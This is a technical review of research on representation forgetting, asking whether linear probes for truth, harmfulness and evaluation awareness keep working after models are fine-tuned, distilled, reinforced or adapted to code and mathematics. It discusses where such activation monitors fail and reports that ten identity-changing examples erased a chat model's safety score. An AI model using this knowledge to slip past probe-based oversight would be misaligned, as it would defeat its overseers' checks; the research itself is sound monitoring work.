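*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi et al., 2022) proposed measuring forgetting with refitted linear probes. It considers a network that learns several image tasks in turn, with shared layers and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. If later training only reorders the shared features, the first task's head receives its inputs in the wrong order and its accuracy collapses, even though the features still contain the same information.

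To find out how often something like this happens, they trained networks on sequences of tasks and refitted a linear classifier for the old tasks along the way. One sequence went from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to indoor scenes, birds and flowers. Others split a single dataset into as many as 200 tasks of five classes each. The table shows accuracy on the first of ten tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small images, after training without any protection against forgetting.

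| Network | Original head, after task 1 | Original head, after task 10 | Refitted probe, after task 10 | Performance forgetting | Representation forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% | 61.4 points | About 17 points |
| ResNet-18, four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% | 62.1 points | About 13 points |
| ResNet-101 (deeper) | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% | 63.1 points | About 15 points |

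The last column is calculated by assuming that a probe fitted right after the first task would have matched the head's accuracy. On that assumption, about three-quarters of the apparent forgetting is mismatch. Larger networks forget less than the small one when measured with refitted probes, although they appear to forget just as much when measured with the original heads.

In a simpler experiment with two tasks, a ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%. A refitted probe on its last block lost only 5.7 points, and probes on the first two blocks improved slightly. Davari and colleagues compared these results with an earlier study's values for centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations differ only by rotation and overall scale. The score in the last block was only 0.22, so the activations had changed by much more than a rotation,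 but a linear classifier could still separate most of the classes.

The gap also depended on the training objective. Standard cross-entropy training rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. Supervised contrastive training makes activations more similar for images of the same class and less similar for images of different classes. With cross-entropy, refitted accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task kept falling through the next several tasks. With the supervised contrastive objective, it dropped at first and then stayed level or even rose, eventually exceeding the accuracy of a method designed to limit forgetting. With a version of the contrastive objective that used no labels, accuracy started lower, dropped once and then hardly changed.

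Part of this advantage may come from learning less about the new tasks. In the sequence that began with ImageNet, contrastive training was about four points less accurate than cross-entropy on birds and flowers, though equally accurate on scenes. Language models also learn by cross-entropy, but over a whole vocabulary and varied text, so these results don't predict how much they will forget.

### Facts that disappear and return

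In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model from scratch on six facts about each of 100,000 invented people, including their birthday, university and employer. They then taught it to answer questions about these people and, after that, about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

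At each checkpoint, Zheng and colleagues retrained a copy of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the held-out people was nearly 100% after those 150 steps and still 96% at the end of training on the new people. This is strong evidence that the model had kept the facts. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but not supply the missing answers. They call this spurious forgetting, a loss of "task alignment" rather than of knowledge.

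Their theoretical explanation has a consequence for probes that they did not test. In a linear layer with output Y = WX, suppose training adds an update ΔW such that

Wᵀ ΔW = 0

The change in the output, ΔW X, is then perpendicular to every original output. A difference-of-means direction is a combination of original outputs, so a given input to that layer would keep exactly the same score along it. An old probe could therefore keep working there while the model's accuracy collapsed. Zheng and colleagues found nearly perpendicular updates mainly in the bottom layers, and only in the later part of training on the new people, so the argument may not apply in higher layers or during the collapse. Freezing the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%, compared with 77% when the team mixed in a fifth of the old data.

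They report a similar reversal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on ten examples that changed the assistant's identity reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the earlier safety training had survived, because a model might learn a behaviour as simple as refusal from ten examples anyway. Running the same ten refusals on a model that never had safety training would help distinguish these explanations.

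Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that forgotten facts can partly come back without retraining on old data. They invented two groups of people, drew each group's cities, employers and other details from separate lists, and trained a small transformer on both groups. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from the second group's lists. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

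A simplified model explains the collapse. It stores each fact under a vector

k_i = √α μ + √(1−α) e_i

where μ is common to all facts, e_i is specific to one fact, and α sets how much they share. To a first approximation, training on new facts moves the hidden activation of every old fact at the same rate,

dh/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average gradient of the error on the new facts with respect to their activations. All the old activations therefore shift together towards the new answers, which hides the old facts but barely changes their positions relative to one another. The model's normalisation layer then makes the shift temporary. It fixes the length of each activation, so a large common component leaves less room for the part that identifies an individual fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift gets in their way and training reverses it.

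When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change from the transformer's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. Before normalisation, such a common shift would affect a frozen probe's threshold but not its AUROC. The slow, fact-specific changes, however, could erode the signal the probe detects.

The collapse also occurred in the pretrained OLMo-2 1B, but recovery depended on the kind of new facts it was trained on. Recall of old facts returned when the new facts were random attributes of invented people, but kept declining when they were about real products, whose manufacturer can be partly guessed from the product type. In both cases, removing the largest singular component from each weight update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random component of equal size had no effect. Much of the decline was therefore a loss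 of access to the old facts, even where further training did not reverse it. The two sets of new facts also differ in other ways that may explain the difference in recovery, and these results come from only one model.

A model can also keep a representation at some token positions and change it at others. *Represented but misread* (2026) took probes trained on base models to detect a text's authorship and applied them to post-trained models. The probes' average loss of separation at the text's own tokens was at most 0.15 standard deviations at any depth, but they transferred only partially at the position where the model forms its answer. A researcher who fitted a probe at the answer position could therefore conclude that the model had reorganised the concept, even though its representation at the text's tokens had hardly moved.

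### When the representation itself erodes

Information can disappear if training continues long enough. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They then continued training on sequences that used only half of the expansions. To test whether the model still treated a deleted expansion as a synonym, they measured

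q = (1/d) E[ĥ(x) · ĥ(Rx)]

where x is a sequence, Rx is the same sequence with one expansion replaced by a deleted synonym, ĥ is the activation after standardising each of its d coordinates, and E is the average over sequences. A value near 1 means that the model represents the two sequences in the same way.

The share of deleted expansions in the model's own output soon fell from one-half to almost zero, but q stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before it started to fall. At about the time q started to fall, the model also became worse at using deleted expansions in the context to predict what came next, so the fall in q reflected the loss of something the model had been using.

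The time until the output changes is proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time until the representation changes is proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower change to noise that accumulates in the weights. A random walk with steps of size η covers a distance of about η√t in t steps, so reaching a given distance takes a time proportional to 1/η². Weight decay made the loss occur earlier, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it.

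They found a similar delay in a transformer trained on two languages and then on only one. Most continued pretraining restricts the data less than this. Legal text, for example, still describes theft and violence, which should help preserve a model's representation of harm.

### Concepts in continual pretraining

The study closest to ordinary continued pretraining is by Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* They took 1,000 concepts, half concrete and half abstract, and replaced their names with invented ones, so that a model had to learn that some unfamiliar word has four legs or can run. They trained GPT-2 Large and three newer models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on these facts and then on unrelated biographies. For each fact, let s_0, s_1 and s_2 be the logit of the correct answer before training, after the concept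 stage and after the biographies. Then

learning = s_1 − s_0

forgetting = s_1 − s_2

Both quantities, averaged over the facts about a concept, varied widely between concepts. The model also tended to forget more about concepts it had learned more strongly. Yao and colleagues extracted a circuit for each concept, the part of the model's computation that preserves at least 70% of its performance on those facts. GPT-2 Large tended to learn more about concepts with denser circuits (a rank correlation of 0.45) and to forget more about them (0.46). During the biography stage, circuit density rose and then gradually declined.

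Some of that last relationship may be an arithmetic artifact, because s_1 appears in both quantities. If the three logits were independent and varied equally across concepts, learning and forgetting would still have a correlation of about 0.5. A circuit measure that only tracked s_1 would also correlate with both. Comparing concepts with similar values of s_1 would help show whether dense circuits are more vulnerable.

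Related concepts interfered with each other. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept together with the 100 most similar ones, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.76 when the other concepts were the 100 least similar. The other three models showed the same pattern. Training on a new domain might therefore do more damage when its concepts are similar to those of an old domain.

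All of these results concern performance forgetting. Yao and colleagues did not refit a readout after training on the biographies, so a lower logit could mean that the model had lost the concept or had only become less likely to give the answer. Circuits can't distinguish these cases either, because they describe how the model produces an answer and may omit information it no longer uses.

### Subspaces that move in weight space

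Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, studied which changes to the weights bring a forgotten task back. Their main model was a transformer with about 500,000 parameters that learned to copy, reverse and sort sequences of digits and to do modular addition. They continued training on one task until another deteriorated, then trained briefly on the original mixture again. They repeated the procedure with DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, training only small added matrices known as LoRA adapters. If θ_forg and θ_rec are the weights before and after this last stage, the recovery displacement is

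Δ = θ_rec − θ_forg

For any candidate subspace of the weights, they calculated how much of Δ it contains, as a share of the squared length.

| Subspace of the adapter weights | Share of Δ |
|---|---|
| Main gradient directions for the task before forgetting | Under 2% |
| Main gradient directions for the task after forgetting | About 15% |
| First 10 steps of recovery | About 77% |

In the small transformer, the task's main gradient directions also turned quickly. Their overlap with the starting subspace fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 in 100 recovery steps. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko conclude that recovery happens in a low-dimensional subspace that moves during training.

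The 77% is less surprising than it looks, because the 50-step displacement includes the first 10 steps. In another test, training the adapters only within the fixed subspace measured after forgetting improved accuracy by 0.052, nearly as much as the 0.060 without the restriction. But in the small transformer, the same kind of restriction reduced final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.10. A fixed subspace can therefore support much of the recovery in some cases, even if unrestricted training recovers differently.

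The evidence for large models is limited. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gradients of some weights concentrated in fewer directions than random vectors of the same length, but in the 7-billion-parameter version the two were indistinguishable. More importantly, these are subspaces of weights, while concept directions are vectors of activations. An update perpendicular to every input to a layer changes the layer's weights but not its output, so a weight subspace can rotate substantially without changing a concept direction.

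The two spaces are connected, however. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single gradient step on true and false statements shifted activations in a direction that had a cosine similarity of up to 0.58 with the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. The match disappeared at a learning rate ten times higher. The result is a reason to measure activations during recovery, but it doesn't show that truth directions drift in large models.

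### Has the refitted probe relearned the concept?

The most serious objection to representation forgetting is that a refitted probe is trained on the old labels again, so it may learn a new way to predict them. For example, if continued training erased everything Olmo 3 had learned about harm, a probe refitted on BeaverTails and Alpaca could still do as well as it does on the untrained model, and representation forgetting would appear close to zero.

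Later training can also create useful new features. In another experiment by Davari and colleagues, the network saw each image only once, and its accuracy on the first task was 18.6% just after learning it. A probe refitted nine tasks later scored 39.8%. Some of the gain probably came from training the probe more thoroughly than the original head, but some may have come from features learned in the later tasks. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a similar warning from van de Ven and colleagues and therefore adds a test that resets the classifier and measures how much performance returns. If the new classifier is trained on the old labels, features learned later could raise its score too.

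*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a refitted probe's high score can be misleading. A frozen truth probe and one refitted to a new prompt both had perfect accuracy on trials where the model followed an instruction to tell an ally the truth. On trials where it dealt with a rival, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. The refitted probe had evidently learned something that coincided with truth only in the first setting. Refitting worked better on a different task, where frozen directions scored as low as 0.282 while refitted probes reached 1.000.

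Refitting with very few labels gives the probe less opportunity to learn a complicated substitute. Davari and colleagues tried this with the contrastive objective, building the classifier from the average activation of five images per class. After ten tasks, the classifier scored 48.0% on the first task, where guessing would give 10%. The network must still have had useful features for those classes, although they might have come from the other nine tasks. Ruling that out would require the same five-image test on a network that was never trained on the first task.

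Small samples can also exaggerate forgetting. Suppose two classes form round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 3 apart, and the difference of means is estimated from five examples per class. In 100 dimensions, the estimated direction gives an AUROC of about 0.82. If continued training spreads the clouds over 400 dimensions, the AUROC falls to about 0.69, although the classes are as far apart as before. Researchers should therefore report accuracy after refitting for a range of sample sizes.

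Control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, help test how much of a probe's accuracy could come from recognising words. Suppose the refitted probe's accuracy on the real labels falls from 0.92 to 0.90, while accuracy on the random labels rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Representation forgetting is only 0.02, but the margin over the control has shrunk from 0.32 to 0.10. The probe could now be getting most of its accuracy by recognising words. This doesn't prove that the concept is lost, since words may have become easier to identify while the concept stayed the same. Control tasks also don't detect cues that depend on style or sentence structure.

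Held-out cases provide a stronger test, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, where the retraining data could not reveal the answers. Yao and colleagues' invented concepts would allow a similar test of linear probes. A researcher could fit a probe on 400 concepts to predict whether each is a living thing, then test it on 100 others whose names appear without any description. Before the model learns the concepts, the probe should perform at chance, which would confirm that the names alone don't reveal the answers. If a probe refitted after training on the biographies still did well while the correct answers' probabilities had fallen, the model would have kept the information but lost some of its ability to use it.

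## What happens to concept directions in code, mathematics and domain-adapted models?

Developers often make a specialist model by continuing the pretraining of a general one. Meta trained Llama 2 further on source code to make Code Llama, another group trained Code Llama on mathematics to make Llemma, and Alibaba's Qwen team made Qwen2.5-Math-7B from Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing such pairs would be a natural test of whether concept directions survive a change of domain, but no published study appears to have done this for truth, sentiment or harmfulness directions. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of further training, where directions turned by about 17° to 44° and frozen probes mostly still ranked examples nearly as well as before.

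### What changes besides the subject matter

Training on a new domain changes which tokens are common. For example, brackets, indentation and repeated variable names make up far more of a program than of a news article. Outlier dimensions in several models push the output towards common words, so new token frequencies could plausibly change the activations for all texts. A harmfulness direction could then rotate even if the new data had nothing to do with harm.

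Changing a model's vocabulary can make comparisons with the original model misleading. If a developer adds tokens for common pieces of code, the two models' tokenizers may split the same prompt differently. A probe that averages activations over the last eight tokens, as Tsatsos's does, would then cover a different stretch of text in each model. Researchers should check that both models receive identical tokens, or choose positions that correspond to the same characters.

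Position encoding is harder to deal with, because it affects every prompt. Many current models use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates inside each attention head. For a token at position *m*, pair *i* of a head with *d* dimensions turns by

m · b^(−2i/d)

radians, where *b* is a constant that the developer chooses. Developers who want a model to handle longer texts often raise *b*. Suppose *d* is 128 and *b* goes from 10,000 to 1,000,000. For pair 32, the angle per token falls from 0.01 to 0.001 radians, so the relative rotation between two tokens 100 positions apart falls from 57° to 6°. This changes what the heads attend to, and therefore the activations, before the weights have learned anything from the new text. Running the original weights with the new value of *b* would show how much of a direction's movement comes from this alone.

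### Harmfulness probes on four base models and their successors

Tsatsos followed harmfulness directions from four base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B) to eight models trained from them. Because Qwen2.5-Math-7B was one of the starting points, the study did not test the step from Qwen2.5 to the mathematics model.

Each base model has a distilled successor and an instruction-tuned one. DeepSeek made the distilled models by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1, without reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned models are Meta's and the Qwen team's released chat versions. None of the eight successors therefore comes from continued pretraining, but distillation still changed the models substantially. For individual prompts, the distilled models' activations had a cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of the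 base model.

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest and divided its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts into eight groups by type, such as figurative language or historical events. He held out one group at a time so that a probe could not succeed by memorizing that group's alarming words. He chose the layer using only the other seven groups, then applied the base model's probe to the successor at the same layer. The table gives averages over the eight held-out groups. The angle is between the two models' difference-of-means directions.

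| Base model | Successor | Angle | AUROC on the base | Frozen probe on the successor | Refitted probe on the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
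| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The frozen probe's AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change. AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the five rotations above 30°, and by +0.006 and +0.027 for the two rotations of about 17°.

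Keeping the old probe loses slightly more performance than these small changes suggest, because the classes are easier to separate in the successor models than in their bases. A refitted probe beats the frozen one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. On the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the frozen probe scores 0.027 higher than it did on the base model, but refitting would add another 0.025.

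Losses may also be larger than these averages. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math model, the 95% interval for the change extends down to −0.045, and the true uncertainty is greater because any two of the eight probes share most of their training prompts. Losses on individual types of prompt can also be much larger than the average. When the test used one fixed layer, the Llama probe's score fell by 0.125 on historical events and 0.062 on privacy after distillation.

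Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, a separate set of 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts. The frozen probes' scores changed by −0.015 to +0.053. For the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, a probe refitted on XSTest scored about 0.06 higher than the frozen one, although the frozen probe had also improved. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math, the frozen probe outscored the refitted one, 0.763 to 0.735. A refitted probe's score is therefore not a true upper limit on the frozen probe's score when the test and training prompts come from different sources.

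The comparison with a text-only classifier, which has no access to the model, is less favourable to the probes. On XSTest, the best such classifier scored 0.728, well below all the base probes. On OR-Bench, it scored 0.640 and the Llama probe scored only 0.669, with overlapping uncertainty intervals, so what transferred in Llama may be mostly sensitivity to alarming language.

Changing the prompts also hurt the probes' performance more than changing the model did. Tsatsos set each base probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but at that threshold the probe caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts in the same model. A probe fitted on ordinary questions could therefore fail on the requests sent to a coding model, which are mostly code, even if domain adaptation had not moved any direction.

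The study shows that a probe can decode harmfulness from a model specialised for mathematics. Among the four bases, the Qwen2.5-Math probe has the lowest AUROC on XSTest but the second highest on OR-Bench (0.747). The study has no probe for the general Qwen2.5-7B, so it is unknown whether the mathematical training raised or lowered these scores.

### Other directions turned about as far

A rotation of 30° to 35° would be more informative if it were specific to harmfulness, so Tsatsos tested this with 38 control directions built from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of these cover every way of splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three are based on whether a prompt starts with "How", contains a capitalised word after the first, or is longer than the median.

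Distillation turned the control directions about as much as the harmfulness direction. In Qwen2.5-Math, the harmfulness direction turned less than the direction from any of the 35 control splits. In the other three families it turned more than all of them, but by only about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction turned more than the harmfulness direction in every family. Sampling noise explains little of this turning, because a split-half correction changed each cosine by at most 0.03.

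The 35 splits are not 35 independent comparisons. Each direction is a difference between averages of the same eight group centres, so all 35 lie in a space of at most seven dimensions. The harm direction turned slightly more than every one of them, but this is not strong evidence of a change specific to harm, and it fits a general change in the activations better. Tsatsos measured the controls only for distillation, so there is no comparable result for the instruction-tuned models.

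The angle also did not reliably predict how much class separation a frozen probe would keep. Frozen probes on the distilled models kept more than the cosine rule for round clouds predicts, but the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern. Their frozen probes kept 8 percentage points more than predicted for Qwen2.5-Math, 4 more for Qwen2.5-32B, 2 fewer for Llama and 7 fewer for Qwen2.5-14B. The models are too few and the error margins too wide to justify expecting a probe to keep more separation than the rule predicts after training on code or mathematics.

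### Reinforcement learning can leave directions almost in place

Some further training barely changes a model's activations. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. Activations for individual prompts had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base, the harmfulness directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, and the frozen probe's AUROC changed by no more than 0.002. He left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

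*SAEPO* (2026), which uses a sparse dictionary to guide reinforcement learning, reports similar results for mathematics and code. The study fitted the dictionary to the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on general web text, then kept the dictionary fixed. It ran the same mathematical solutions and programs through the model before and after training to separate changes in the model from changes in the text.

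| Task | Cosine between activation and reconstruction, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.957 | 0.932 to 0.940 |
| Code | 0.952 | 0.945 to 0.949 |

Even when optimally scaled, a reconstruction with cosine *c* misses a share 1 − c² of the activation's squared length. That share rose from 8% to about 12–13% for mathematics, and from 9% to about 10–11% for code. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most active features stayed in the top 1,000. But a truth direction that lies along minor axes could still turn a lot even when the reconstruction score is high.

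Reinforcement learning sometimes changes concept directions more than this, as it did in Olmo 3, where the frozen binding probe lost accuracy. The length of the run, its learning rate and the concept may matter more than the type of training.

Sparse dictionaries also work fairly well after instruction tuning, with exceptions. According to Tsatsos's review of earlier work, a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary fitted to the chat model. The same approach worked poorly for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues found that base dictionaries reconstructed the activations of chat models 7% to 8% worse across three model families, and that the features stayed relevant but activated in different patterns.

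### Truth probes after training on invented documents

The experiment in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* has a training objective closer to that of domain adaptation. It trains models to predict the next token of ordinary-looking documents, such as news articles and company reports. These describe an invented AI system with an unusual trait, such as a strong concern for animal welfare, and the fictitious company that made it. The experiment uses four traits, each with its own set of documents.

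The study compares two ways of teaching a finished assistant from these documents. One trains the assistant on them directly. The other, which the study calls grafting, trains the base model on them and adds the resulting weight change to the assistant. Both use LoRA adapters in the main experiments.

The truth probes are logistic regressions fitted to the assistant's activations before any of this training, using 1,600 true and false statements of four kinds. Each uses the activation at the last token of a statement at one layer. The study keeps only layers at least 40% of the way through the network where the probe fits its training data well. The table gives the frozen probes' AUROC, averaged over the four traits, on factual statements and on statements about whether a person, company, place or object exists.

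| Model | Training on the documents | Factual statements | Real against fictional or made-up entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | None | 1.000 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-14B | Directly on the assistant | 0.980 | 0.649 |
| Qwen3-14B | Grafted from the base model | 0.991 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 1.000 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Directly on the assistant | 0.964 | 0.819 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Grafted from the base model | 0.999 | 0.829 |

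The frozen probes still separate simple true and false statements well. But the perfect scores before training match the probes' scores on their own training data, which suggests that the factual test reuses those statements. When the study trained probes on three kinds of statement and tested them on the fourth, the average score was 0.947 for Qwen and 0.966 for Llama. Some of the later drop in scores could therefore come from the probes having memorised details of the original activations, rather than from movement of the truth direction.

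The prompt format matters about as much as the training. Adding the chat format without a system prompt lowered the AUROC of the unmodified Qwen model from 1.000 to 0.978, nearly as much as training on the documents did. With both changes, the average AUROC fell to 0.899, and the AUROC for the excessive-optimism trait fell to 0.835. Testing only on plain text can therefore understate the loss in the format that users see.

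The entity results are harder to interpret because the documents changed the models' answers about what is real. Before training, the probability Qwen gave to an entity being real was 87 percentage points higher for real entities than for made-up ones. After direct training, the gap was 31 points, even though the made-up test entities never appeared in the documents. The frozen probe's fall from 0.844 to 0.649 could mean that the truth direction had rotated, or that it had not changed and the model now represented more made-up entities as real.

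A new truth probe, fitted on factual statements in the changed model and then applied to the entities, would help tell these explanations apart. If the new probe also scored about 0.65, a change in what the model represents as true would be the better explanation. If the score returned to 0.84, the old probe had drifted.

In Llama, the probe's ranking mostly held while its scores changed. Direct training reduced the gap in the model's answers between real and made-up entities from 78 points to 23. The gap in the frozen probe's estimated probabilities shrank from 28.6 points to 11.1, but its AUROC over fictional and made-up entities combined fell only from 0.843 to 0.819. The probe still tended to score real entities higher, but a threshold on its probabilities would no longer have worked as intended.

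One control suggests that drift depends on how widely the model applies what it learns. In this control, each training document began with a special marker so that the model could associate the invented reality with it. After direct training, the frozen probes scored at least 0.999 on factual statements in Qwen. The marker also reduced the model's belief in made-up entities, but it weakened the trait that the documents were meant to teach. A developer adapting a model to legal text could test whether a similar marker protects existing probes on ordinary prompts, though the model might then use its legal knowledge less when the marker is absent.

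These experiments may understate the effect of full domain adaptation, because an adapter restricts how the weights can change and the invented documents cover a narrow subject. They could also overstate it, because repetitive documents about one fictitious company might distort a truth representation more than varied mathematical text would.

### A comparison with instruction tuning in Olmo 3

Heidari and colleagues found that the evaluation-awareness direction in Olmo 3 rotated during post-training, by 44° in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34° in the 32-billion-parameter model. Tsatsos measured a rotation of 17° to 34° for harmfulness after instruction tuning. Future studies of code or mathematics models could use these angles as a rough scale, but differences in method could account for much of the difference between the two studies' results.

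Heidari and colleagues used only 16 pairs of prompts and measured at the last token after applying each model's chat template, so the base and post-trained models may have received different tokens. Tsatsos gave the models within each family identical raw text. Both studies found that instruction tuning rotated the directions less in the larger models. Four model families are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason to test any domain-adapted pair at more than one size.

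### How to test a domain-adapted pair

The smallest useful experiment would add one model to Tsatsos's study. His code is public, so a researcher could fit the harmfulness probe on Qwen2.5-7B and apply it unchanged to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a refitted probe for comparison. The result would also show what happens over two successive steps. If the mathematical training had turned the direction by 30° and distillation turned it by another 35° at right angles to the first turn, the total would be

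arccos(cos 30° × cos 35°) ≈ 45°

The total angle could be as small as 5° if the second turn partly reversed the first, or as large as 65° if it continued in the same direction. Tsatsos measured the angles from Qwen2.5-Math, so they don't show whether a Qwen2.5 probe would still work on the distilled reasoning model.

A fuller experiment would cover truth and sentiment as well as harmfulness, and would include a code model. At every layer, it would apply the noise ceilings, control directions and fixed thresholds described earlier.

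Test prompts should include text from the new domain as well as ordinary prose. For a code model, one set could pair harmful everyday questions with harmless ones, and another could pair requests for malicious scripts with requests for similar but legitimate ones. Suppose a frozen probe's AUROC stays at 0.90 on everyday questions but falls from 0.85 to 0.70 on scripts, while a refitted probe still reaches 0.90 on scripts. The old readout would then still work for prose but not for code, and testing only everyday questions would not reveal the failure.

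Released model pairs cannot show whether the new domain caused the drift, because any further training might have caused similar drift. The researcher needs a second copy of the base model, trained on general text for the same number of tokens with the same settings. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses this kind of control in a separate experiment, replacing each invented document with general web text of equal length. If directions turned by 30° in the code-trained copy and 28° in the control, most of the movement would come from resuming training. If the control turned by only 5°, the code would be the more likely cause.
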